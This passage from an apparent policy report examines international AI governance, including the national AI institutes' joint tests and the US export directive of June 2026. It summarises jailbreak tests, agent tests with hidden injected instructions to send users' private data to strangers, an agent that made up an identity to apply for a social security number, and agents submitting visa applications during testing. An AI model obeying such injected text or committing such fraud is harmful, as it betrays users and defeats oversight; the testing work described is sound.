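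Respondents then said whether the conference played an important role in society and whether it should keep making decisions. Average answers did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the versions. Respondents had mostly understood what they read, since they recognised that automatic rules gave their own country less control. Anderson and colleagues conclude that governments can transfer more authority than many assume without a public backlash.

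Their own figures are less conclusive than this suggests. They estimated how the probability of fully agreeing that the conference served an important role changed between its weakest and strongest versions. For Americans, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 13. For Germans, it ran from a fall of 15 points, which could defeat a treaty in a close ratification vote, to a rise of 3. Americans who were extremely interested in international politics were more willing to let the stronger conference continue making decisions, but the interval for that effect ran from 13 to 70 points. These respondents were not significantly more likely to say it served an important role.

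People who saw the conference as democratic and effective were also more likely to see it as legitimate. This part of the study was not an experiment, so some respondents may just have liked the conference and rated it highly on everything. Of those who answered the question, about 35% called the conference undemocratic. Their most common reason was that some of the participating countries were themselves undemocratic, an objection that would also apply to an AI treaty with China. The next most common was the influence of business, which would also be an objection to a partnership that gave Nvidia or OpenAI a formal role.

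Organisations also seem to lose perceived legitimacy when they give powerful states such as the United States and Russia a special say, according to research by Tana Johnson that Dellmuth and colleagues cite. This counts against giving the United States 52% of the vote or forming a council of two superpowers. Yet the few states with frontier developers are unlikely to join without such rights, so designers may have to accept some loss of public approval.

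Politicians can change public opinion too. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2020), in *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations*, tested messages about five organisations on almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society groups had more effect than messages from the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. If an inspectorate halted an American model and the president attacked the decision, the inspectorate's own explanation would probably do little to restore public support.

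Officials and business leaders may matter more than the public in a field as technical as AI. *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance* (Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg, 2021) surveyed 860 members of national and international elites between 2017 and 2019 about three international organisations. Those who were satisfied with how democratic, effective and fair an organisation was tended to have more confidence in it. The experiments with the public had broadly similar results. The survey also suggests that experts would not judge an AI body by its technical results alone.

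### Whom people trust to regulate AI

A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China. It found that 70% thought AI needed regulation and about three-quarters wanted international laws. These figures show support for oversight in general rather than for a treaty body, because respondents could favour both national and international rules, and "international laws" might mean anything from a shared standard to an inspectorate that can stop a training run.

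The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. The median share across countries who said they did was 55% for their own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Americans were about evenly divided over their own government. A US-led coalition would therefore start without the trust of most people in many of its prospective member countries.

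Pew asked about regulating how people use AI, a more familiar task than deciding whether a company may train a dangerous model. A person might also trust the EU to protect consumers without wanting it to command an emergency response. Pew carried out the survey in 2025, and opinion may have changed since AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests and training in 2026. The question also didn't offer the UN or a consortium of national institutes as a choice, so the results can't be used to rank the three forms.

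Pew did not survey people in China. The Melbourne study did, but a Chinese respondent who wants international AI laws would not necessarily accept American inspectors in a Chinese data centre. Public opinion may also matter less in China than the views of a few party leaders, whom surveys do not reach. The exercises do not fill this gap, because RAND's players act as members of American or European cabinets and most of the people who play China in Intelligence Rising come from Western countries.

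## The network of national AI institutes in practice

Pew's survey did not offer a consortium of national institutes as an answer, although one had existed since November 2024. The consortium grew out of a series of summits that began a year earlier at Bletchley Park in England.

### From Bletchley Park to San Francisco

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park. The British and American governments each announced an institute to test the most advanced systems, so that they would have their own technical staff and rely less on what companies told them. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS with funding from Microsoft.

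At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent on AI safety science, and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced that the institutes would form a network. The statement suggested that the institutes might share research and develop tests together, but it set no goals and described no procedure. Germany and Italy signed it and seemed likely to join the network, but Kenya took the last founding place.

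The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed the founders as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the American institute as first chair. The members described themselves as technical organisations in their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) and agreed to work on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. They left the question of how to govern the Network for later discussion. China had signed the Bletchley declaration but had no institute in the Network, an absence that TIME called notable.

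Governments and foundations also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices. Each donor funded its own programme rather than contributing to a common budget. The total seems to count only the first year of South Korea's four-year pledge. It also includes $3.8 million from USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration closed in 2025.

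Members met again at the Paris summit in February 2025, in Vancouver that July and in San Diego in December. After San Diego they dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's new role as Network Coordinator. The ten founders were still the only members when they met in Seoul in July 2026. India, which had hosted that year's summit, had not joined.

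### Ten institutes and no common head

The Network has no treaty, common budget or director. CSIS found that in 2024 the Network's members had agreed no voting rule, so they worked by consensus or opted in to projects. A member can therefore skip an exercise, as the United States did in July 2025, even though it sent a representative to the directors' meeting that month. Britain's role as coordinator mainly gives it more work, such as leading the drafting of guidance in 2026, and it cannot order another institute to run a test or publish a result.

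CSIS wanted members that contributed more to have more say, and wanted the United States to earn leadership of the Network this way. Its reasons were partly commercial. The EU AI Office was about to write a code of practice for frontier developers, almost all of them American, and the Network would give Washington a chance to influence it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) also said openly that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and a consortium leaves each member free to advocate for its own interests.

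The table shows where the members are based and how often they have run models in the Network's joint tests. The staff and budget figures come mostly from 2024, when CSIS put typical budgets at around $10 million a year and the staff of the more established institutes at 20 to 30. A dash means CSIS gave no separate figure in its text.

| Member | Where it sits | Staff and money | Can it compel access to a model? | Joint tests in which it ran models (of three) |
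|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | More than 30 researchers; about £50 million a year | No | 3 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | – | No | 3 |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | – | No | 2 |
| United States | NIST, in the Commerce Department | $10 million a year (2026) | No | 1 |
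| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | About 50 staff planned for its safety unit | Yes, for models on the EU market | 1 |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | No | 1 |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | $1.8 million a year for work on synthetic content | No | 1 |
| France | INESIA, which links existing state laboratories | – | No | 1 |
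| Canada | Federal industry department | C$50 million pledged, period not stated | No | 0 |
| Kenya | National AI safety institute | Permanent team, no dedicated computing on record | No | 0 |

The access column reflects CSIS's finding that only the EU office had a regulatory role. The last column comes from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which used the published reports to record what each institute had done. Some institutes may have done work that the reports leave out.

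The NIST AI Consortium is a different body, despite its name. Its roughly 280 members are companies, universities and other organisations that advise the American standards agency and do not represent governments. NIST set it up in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and later removed "safety" from its name too. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST has published no record of the consortium's meetings or achievements.

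### The pilot and the language test

The Network has published three joint tests. In the first, a pilot in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released. They used three sets of questions: school mathematics problems, questions about short passages, and exam questions in 14 languages. Experts from the three institutes met every week and recorded each choice they made.

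The institutes knew that Llama would probably score close to the maximum on the first two sets. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that they wanted to learn how to test together rather than discover anything new about the model. They found that small differences in method could change the scores, such as whether a team showed the model a few solved examples before asking the questions. The model also did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

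Singapore, Japan and Britain led a larger test, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part, which tested whether safeguards hold up in ten languages. The institutes took 699 English prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). They translated these into nine other languages, from French to Telugu. Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, using its own testing platform. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then speakers of the language at the institutes judged the answers too.

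More than 80% of one model's answers and more than 60% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, though within 10 to 15%, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions, which a tester who only counted warnings would have missed.

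The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, so the problem was not limited to languages with little training data. Some reviewers also changed their minds when they read the same prompt again. Japan repeated the test in Japanese and Australia in Mandarin, both on slightly different computing set-ups, to check whether the set-up affected the results.

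Vij and colleagues say that both models had 20 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This is true of Gemma 2, but the open versions of Mistral Large have 123 billion, so it is unclear which Mistral model someone repeating the test should use.

### The test of AI agents

By July 2025 the institutes had moved on to testing AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this test, in which every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cyberattacks.

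The fraud and leakage part tested two unnamed models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. Singapore ran the tests, two other AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and the institutes' reviewers decided whether each agent had passed.

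Depending on the language, the larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. The best rates in the February test were about 99%. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the models and tasks differed and because the low scores reflect incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour. Agents failed some harmless tasks if they couldn't use a tool, and in English they could not complete about 30% of harmless tasks. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. One made up an identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

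The AI judges did worse than they had on chat answers. One disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, depending on the language. They were usually too lenient. When an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, for example, both judges classed the task as harmless. Institutes that want to test many models quickly therefore cannot yet leave the marking to AI judges.

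For the cyber part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises. All three started with the same settings, then each changed some, such as how random the model's answers were or how much text it could produce. Most changes made little difference. The choice of exercises mattered far more, since both models did much worse on the professional-level set than on the easier one.

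Results also varied by chance. On the easier set, the models had ten attempts at each exercise, and one model solved 57% of the exercises on some attempts but not on others. Two institutes that each tried such an exercise once could get opposite results. After the February test, Vij and colleagues had recommended several runs, but the fraud and leakage part used only one for each model and language. The institutes did adopt other lessons from February, such as using two AI judges and hiding the judges' verdicts from the human reviewers.

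Mostly, though, a lead institute ran the models and the others marked the answers. National measurement institutes compare their work more strictly, since each weighs the same kilogram before seeing the others' results. The cyber part came closest to this, because three institutes ran the same models from the same starting point.

### Effect on developers

None of these tests was likely to change a release. The models named in the first two were already public. The later reports do not identify which model received which score, so customers could not use them to choose a safer model. Vij and colleagues include a chapter of possible lessons for developers, but these are not binding. No company is publicly known to have delayed or withdrawn a model because of a joint test.

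Britain and the United States came closer to release decisions when they worked as a pair. Their institutes had access to Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before its release on 22 October 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Both found that people could "routinely" get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic released it anyway, and the institutes published their findings about four weeks later. They also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

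Anthropic may have fixed some problems privately before the release, since testers normally share what they find with the company. But the public cannot tell whether it did, and the other eight members of the Network had no formal part in the decision.

### Guidance instead of tests

Adan and colleagues found no further joint test published by October 2026, more than a year after the test of agents. The Network turned to guidance on how to test. In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and check performance in different languages. They had not agreed on how much evaluators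 should publish when a result could help someone misuse a model.

The network's members completed their first full guide in time for the Seoul meeting in July. The guide is for evaluators who test models independently of the developer. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability, keep records and find errors. It builds on an American guide from NIST. The members plan to write more guidance, particularly on agents.

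Three institutes also published their own papers on the questions left open. The Canadian institute argued for publishing as much as possible while holding back details that would help people build weapons or attack computers. France's INESIA advised evaluators with little money to first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then start with a quick test and go deeper only if it finds something.

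The French advice points to a gap in the work of the Network, whose guidance explains to evaluators how to measure a dangerous ability. The British summary mentions no agreed level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Before the launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had suggested that members seek agreement on companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Ten governments would find it harder to agree on these frameworks than on testing methods, since an agreement could cost some of their companies money.

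### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also led to a shared review of the science, now called the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. About 30 governments, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominate members of an expert panel that comments on drafts. Bengio and the writers he leads decide the final text. The British institute hosts the secretariat with help from Mila, which Bengio founded. AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) lists the first version among the British institute's own publications. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

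The Report involves more countries than the Network does. China, for example, nominated a panel member for the 2025 edition. This is partly because governments have to do little to take part. The Report summarises published research, so they do not have to open laboratories or share secrets. But because no government can veto the text, any of them can also say that it never agreed to the conclusions. Britain's role is another weakness if other states come to see the Report as a British product.

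Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she calls the Network one of the most tangible results of the summits and proposes linking its institutes with the UN's new scientific panel. The institutes could then supply measurements to a body that represents far more countries, if their governments agreed to share them.

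### Drift, uneven capacity and voluntary access

Critics of the new name suspected that the members had lost interest in safety. MLex, a news service on regulation, ran the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The British government replied that the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Network's mission was to build trust in AI.

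The Network's work partly supports the critics. At the launch, Raimondo said, "We can't release models that are going to endanger people", and the members issued a joint statement on how to assess risks. By February 2026, the members listed as an open question whether evaluators should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm. However, the 2025 tests dealt with crime, fraud and hacking, and the methods they improved help find dangers whatever the Network calls itself. The new name may also have made it easier for the United States to stay, after the Trump administration had removed "safety" from its own institute's name. International bodies with technical tasks have tended to outlive those that deal with security, so a narrower Network could last longer but do less about the most serious risks.

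A second complaint is that a few members control the work. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In July 2025 Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the marking guide. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Network has no Indian member to check the marking in Telugu and Hindi, and the Kenyan reviewers who could spot errors in Kiswahili had little control over the scoring system.

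Money doesn't fully explain this. Canada is rich and has no record of running a model in any of the tests either, and Adan and colleagues accept that the documents cannot show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run one. Australia had no institute in early 2025, so it borrowed researchers from its national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The number of members that ran models rose from three in the pilot to four in the language test and six in the test of agents. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of a test. That would cost more and take longer, but it would turn more of the exercises into real comparisons between laboratories.

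The members' dependence on companies is harder to fix. Except for the EU office, members can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. The American institute's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Three months later, *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) noted that Britain seemed to be moving away from making such tests compulsory.

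A developer's government can also block access to models, as Britain found in 2026 when an American order stopped companies from sharing unreleased models with its institute. Narayan announced in October that Britain had regained access after talks with Washington. When Bloomberg asked him how long this would last, he replied that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. He was still very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Britain was the Network's coordinator at the time, but that role gave it no right to the models and no authority over the American government.

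## Coordination led by the United States in practice

In 2026 the United States made several decisions that its partners could only react to, including stopping and then resuming British testing. It had already used export law in June to bar foreigners from two new models, and throughout the year it built up Pax Silica, a coalition to protect the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI.

### The June directive

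Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June, after the US government and UK AISI had helped test its safeguards. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that around 50 organisations used Mythos 5 to look for security flaws so that they could repair them before attackers found them.

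At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including people in the United States and its own employees. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. It could not easily separate American users from foreign ones at scale, so it switched off both models for everyone.

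The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company had seen a demonstration in which the jailbroken model found a few minor software flaws, all already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. But S&P Global (2026) reports no technical findings from his testimony, so it is hard to judge which side was right.

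Britain asked for an exemption, but Washington replied that there was "zero chance" of one, according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some trusted organisations, all of them American. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

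In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the US government on standards and future releases, and inform it of malicious activity. The commitments quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* do not include informing any other government. At the US government's request, OpenAI also delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

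### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June letter the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Unlike ordinary licences, these letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to Kessler, so the Commerce Department could on its own withdraw a product worldwide in an evening.

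The legal basis was weak, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter relied on a regulation about military intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered every foreigner. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

A more basic question is whether a company exports a model when it lets somebody use it. Suppose a French engineer working briefly in Boston asks Fable 5 to check some code. Under American rules, showing her controlled technology can count as exporting it to France. But she sees only an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers, and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that a rival can collect huge numbers of answers and use them to train a copy, a method called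 distillation. However, the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can, with effort, work out the original code from it.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question. If the government imposed such controls again and a judge rejected its legal theory, the United States would lose its quickest way to withdraw a model.

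The directive also seemed to contradict an order that President Trump had signed ten days earlier, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them. But it also leaves existing legal powers untouched, and the Commerce Department used one of them to impose a mandatory licence requirement, though it was temporary and covered a single company.

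Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June what evidence he had and whether other models had the same abilities. The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) also asks who in the administration could restore access. If members of Congress had to ask this, a foreign minister would have been even less likely to know whom to persuade.

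### Britain's interrupted testing

The September dispute is harder to reconstruct. According to NDTV Profit, Bloomberg reported that the administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure. Reuters described this as a request in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Neither report names the official who made it or cites any legal power to enforce it. Companies still had reason to comply, because Kessler had already warned that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if developers did not follow the procedure in the June order.

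UK AISI lost the chance to review Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. The institute kept its staff and methods and could still test released models. But without pre-release access, it can't warn British ministers about a new model's dangers until people are already using it, unless the company or the Americans share their findings.

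On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. Narayan partly credited a recent summit with King Charles, where ministers and technology executives had talked. American developers can now share new models with UK AISI without displeasing the administration, but they do not have to. The institute's access therefore depends on each developer's consent and on Washington not objecting again. Narayan declined to call the arrangement permanent.

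The interruption was far shorter than the break in atomic cooperation after 1946, but Britain again could not make the Americans keep their side of the arrangement. Prime Minister Burnham also wants Britain to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles on frontier AI, while Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein it in. If Britain presses hard for rules that Washington dislikes, it may risk losing the access that makes its advice valuable.

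### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, protects supply chains for semiconductors, critical minerals, energy and advanced manufacturing. It does not test models. India became the tenth signatory in February 2026, joining the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Six of the ten also belong to the Network of AI institutes, where they can compare tests.

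India also agreed to a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation when it joined. News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026) contrasts this with "restrictive, fear-based regulatory regimes". The commitment suggests that Washington sees the coalition partly as a way to discourage its partners from regulating American companies, though India may well have preferred light regulation anyway.

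The same ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they agree that they need to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The technologies include software, materials and know-how that would give "hostile actors" a military advantage or economic leverage over the signatories. The infrastructure includes ports, power supplies and communications networks that AI supply chains depend on. The governments promise to treat protecting both as a "shared endeavor" and to set up working groups.

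The State Department proposes five groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in important sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI.

The last group comes closest to safety work. At the November meeting, an Emirati delegate discussed model security with the president of CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). Protecting a model from theft is useful, but it does not show whether the model could help somebody make a weapon. Delegates also discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, so there may be few results before mid-2027.

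The declaration has no voting rule, budget, penalty or procedure for leaving, and it leaves each government to enforce its own policies. COCOM also had no treaty, but its members worked from agreed lists of goods. Pax Silica's members have so far only described the kinds of technology they want to protect.

Because advanced American AI chips come under US export rules, the US government could set conditions on their use without getting its partners' agreement or going through a working group. On the day of the signing, the Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese-owned companies from using these chips in third countries' data centres, according to Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. Several of the coalition's members host or want to host such data centres.

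The coalition may soon grow. Anews reported that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads it, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. Of these, the Netherlands would matter most for chips, because chipmakers depend on Dutch machines. China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings", although the declaration does not mention China.

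### Who gives orders in Washington

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Trump's post in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

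Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator without a background in technology. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) adds that Trump still takes advice on AI from the investor David Sacks, who held the informal title of AI czar before Clayton, and from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips, therefore has direct access to the president that America's allies cannot count on.

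The table shows the main offices as of December 2026.

| Office | Answers to | Work on AI | What it can require of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | President and his chief of staff | Recommends policy, follows up the September accord and plans incident reporting | Nothing under its own authority so far |
| CAISI, renamed CAISSI, in NIST | Commerce Secretary | Tests models | Nothing; developers agree to tests |
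| Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce Secretary | Controls exports of chips and, in June, of two models | An export licence, by private letter if it chooses |
| National Security Agency | Secretary of War | Decides which models have advanced enough cyber skills to be "covered frontier models" | Nothing; early access is voluntary |
| Treasury | President | Leads a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs | Nothing; companies join voluntarily |
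| State Department | President | Leads Pax Silica | Nothing; it deals with governments |

In a case like June's, the government can restrict a model most quickly through the Commerce Department alone. CAISI assesses the model, the export control bureau prepares a letter, and the Commerce Secretary signs it. The bureau asked Congress for $301 million for enforcement, 30 times CAISI's budget. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the bureau's officers also police many other exports, but the government has far more people to enforce a restriction than to assess whether a model warrants one.

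The June order gives the government other ways to learn about a model before its release. Under a voluntary system, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a covered frontier model and give the government up to 30 days with it before other trusted partners get access. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA are jointly responsible for designing the system, and they consult several other offices, including the Commerce Department.

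The White House accord of September is also voluntary. The heads of six technology companies promised safety checks, which Trump called "morally binding". 444's *Trump az amerikai hírszerzés vezetőjét nevezte ki AI-cárnak* (2026) notes that the accord contains no legally enforceable limits and that the companies can in effect choose their own auditors and supervisory boards. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a group that follows up on the accord, but the accord gives them no penalty to apply if a company chooses a friendly auditor.

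The Force's October statement on incidents sounded stricter. Its leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Reuters reported that developers must report security incidents, but on 17 October Clayton was still considering whether to make reports mandatory (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). The Force had discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting two days earlier. The statement therefore warned companies without creating a new legal duty.

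Anthropic's agents had given the Force a reason to ask for prompt reports when they submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. Michael is designing a system to give the government early warning of such incidents, as well as of hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's recommendations are due in mid-February 2027, about 120 days after it adopted its charter on 15 October. Foreign governments also need warnings when an American model damages their systems, but the published plans do not provide for any.

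### Speed and leverage

The June directive is the best evidence for relying on a lead state. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same day. Neither the Network nor UK AISI could have compelled it to comply. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 also suggests a government with this power may often only need to ask. If a model a week from launch really could break into an electricity grid, the American government could act in time.

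The decision was fast, but it may not have been right. The Commerce Department acted without the review by other departments that an ordinary licence involves, and it lifted the restriction less than three weeks later. The restriction prevented an unknown number of attacks if the danger was serious. If Anthropic's account was correct, it took a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems and prevented little, because attackers could use other models. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift the restriction.

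Export law is also poorly suited to safety because it restricts users by nationality. Lutnick's letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not quickly check who was American. If companies build reliable nationality checks, a similar letter could leave a dangerous model available to everyone in the United States, including criminals, while shutting out allied hospitals and banks. Such a letter also would not stop a company from training a dangerous model at home. A government that wanted to halt training would need a different legal power or the company's agreement.

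Access to developers is another advantage. UK AISI worked on Fable 5's safeguards because Anthropic agreed, and it probably learned more from that work than it would have from public models. Under the June order, however, the US government gets early access itself and a say in who gets access next. Its partners have no right to be included.

### What partners cannot control

Britain regained its testing rights through a minister's personal efforts and with help from a royal summit. It also has the best-funded institute of its kind, which American companies find useful. Kenya belongs to the Network too, but it would have much less to offer if Washington withdrew its access. Even Britain did not get the exemption it requested for its users in June. A partner with a vote could at least have made the United States give its reasons before the decision.

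American politics can also change the terms. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a supply chain blacklist. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the dispute was easing in some parts of the government when the directive arrived. Nothing published shows that the dispute caused the directive, but allied governments could not rule this out, and they lost access either way.

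Clayton's priorities create a more lasting problem for America's allies. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that leading the race would help the United States deal with the other risks. The Force's task is to keep America ahead and protect Americans. Allies may benefit from both, but they would need the Force to restrain an American company even when the danger fell mainly on foreigners and the delay helped China.

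British politicians responded to the June directive by asking how to depend less on the United States. Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government in the House of Lords, said Britain should develop "technologies that no one else can do without". Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund, an American research group, called for "managed interdependence". Both ideas aim for the kind of lasting leverage that served partners best in earlier American-led projects.

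Japan and South Korea keep such leverage under the San Francisco Declaration, which leaves them in control of their own exports to the chip industry. The declaration's preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but gives no member a right to American models. If the Commerce Department sent another letter like June's, the signatories could not cite the declaration to keep their access.

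## Treaty and United Nations bodies in practice

A treaty could give partners a right of access to AI models, which the San Francisco Declaration does not. States have already negotiated a treaty on AI, but it deals with human rights rather than access. The United Nations has two new bodies that study and discuss AI. In the autumn of 2026, more than thirty governments asked for something stronger.

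### The Council of Europe's convention

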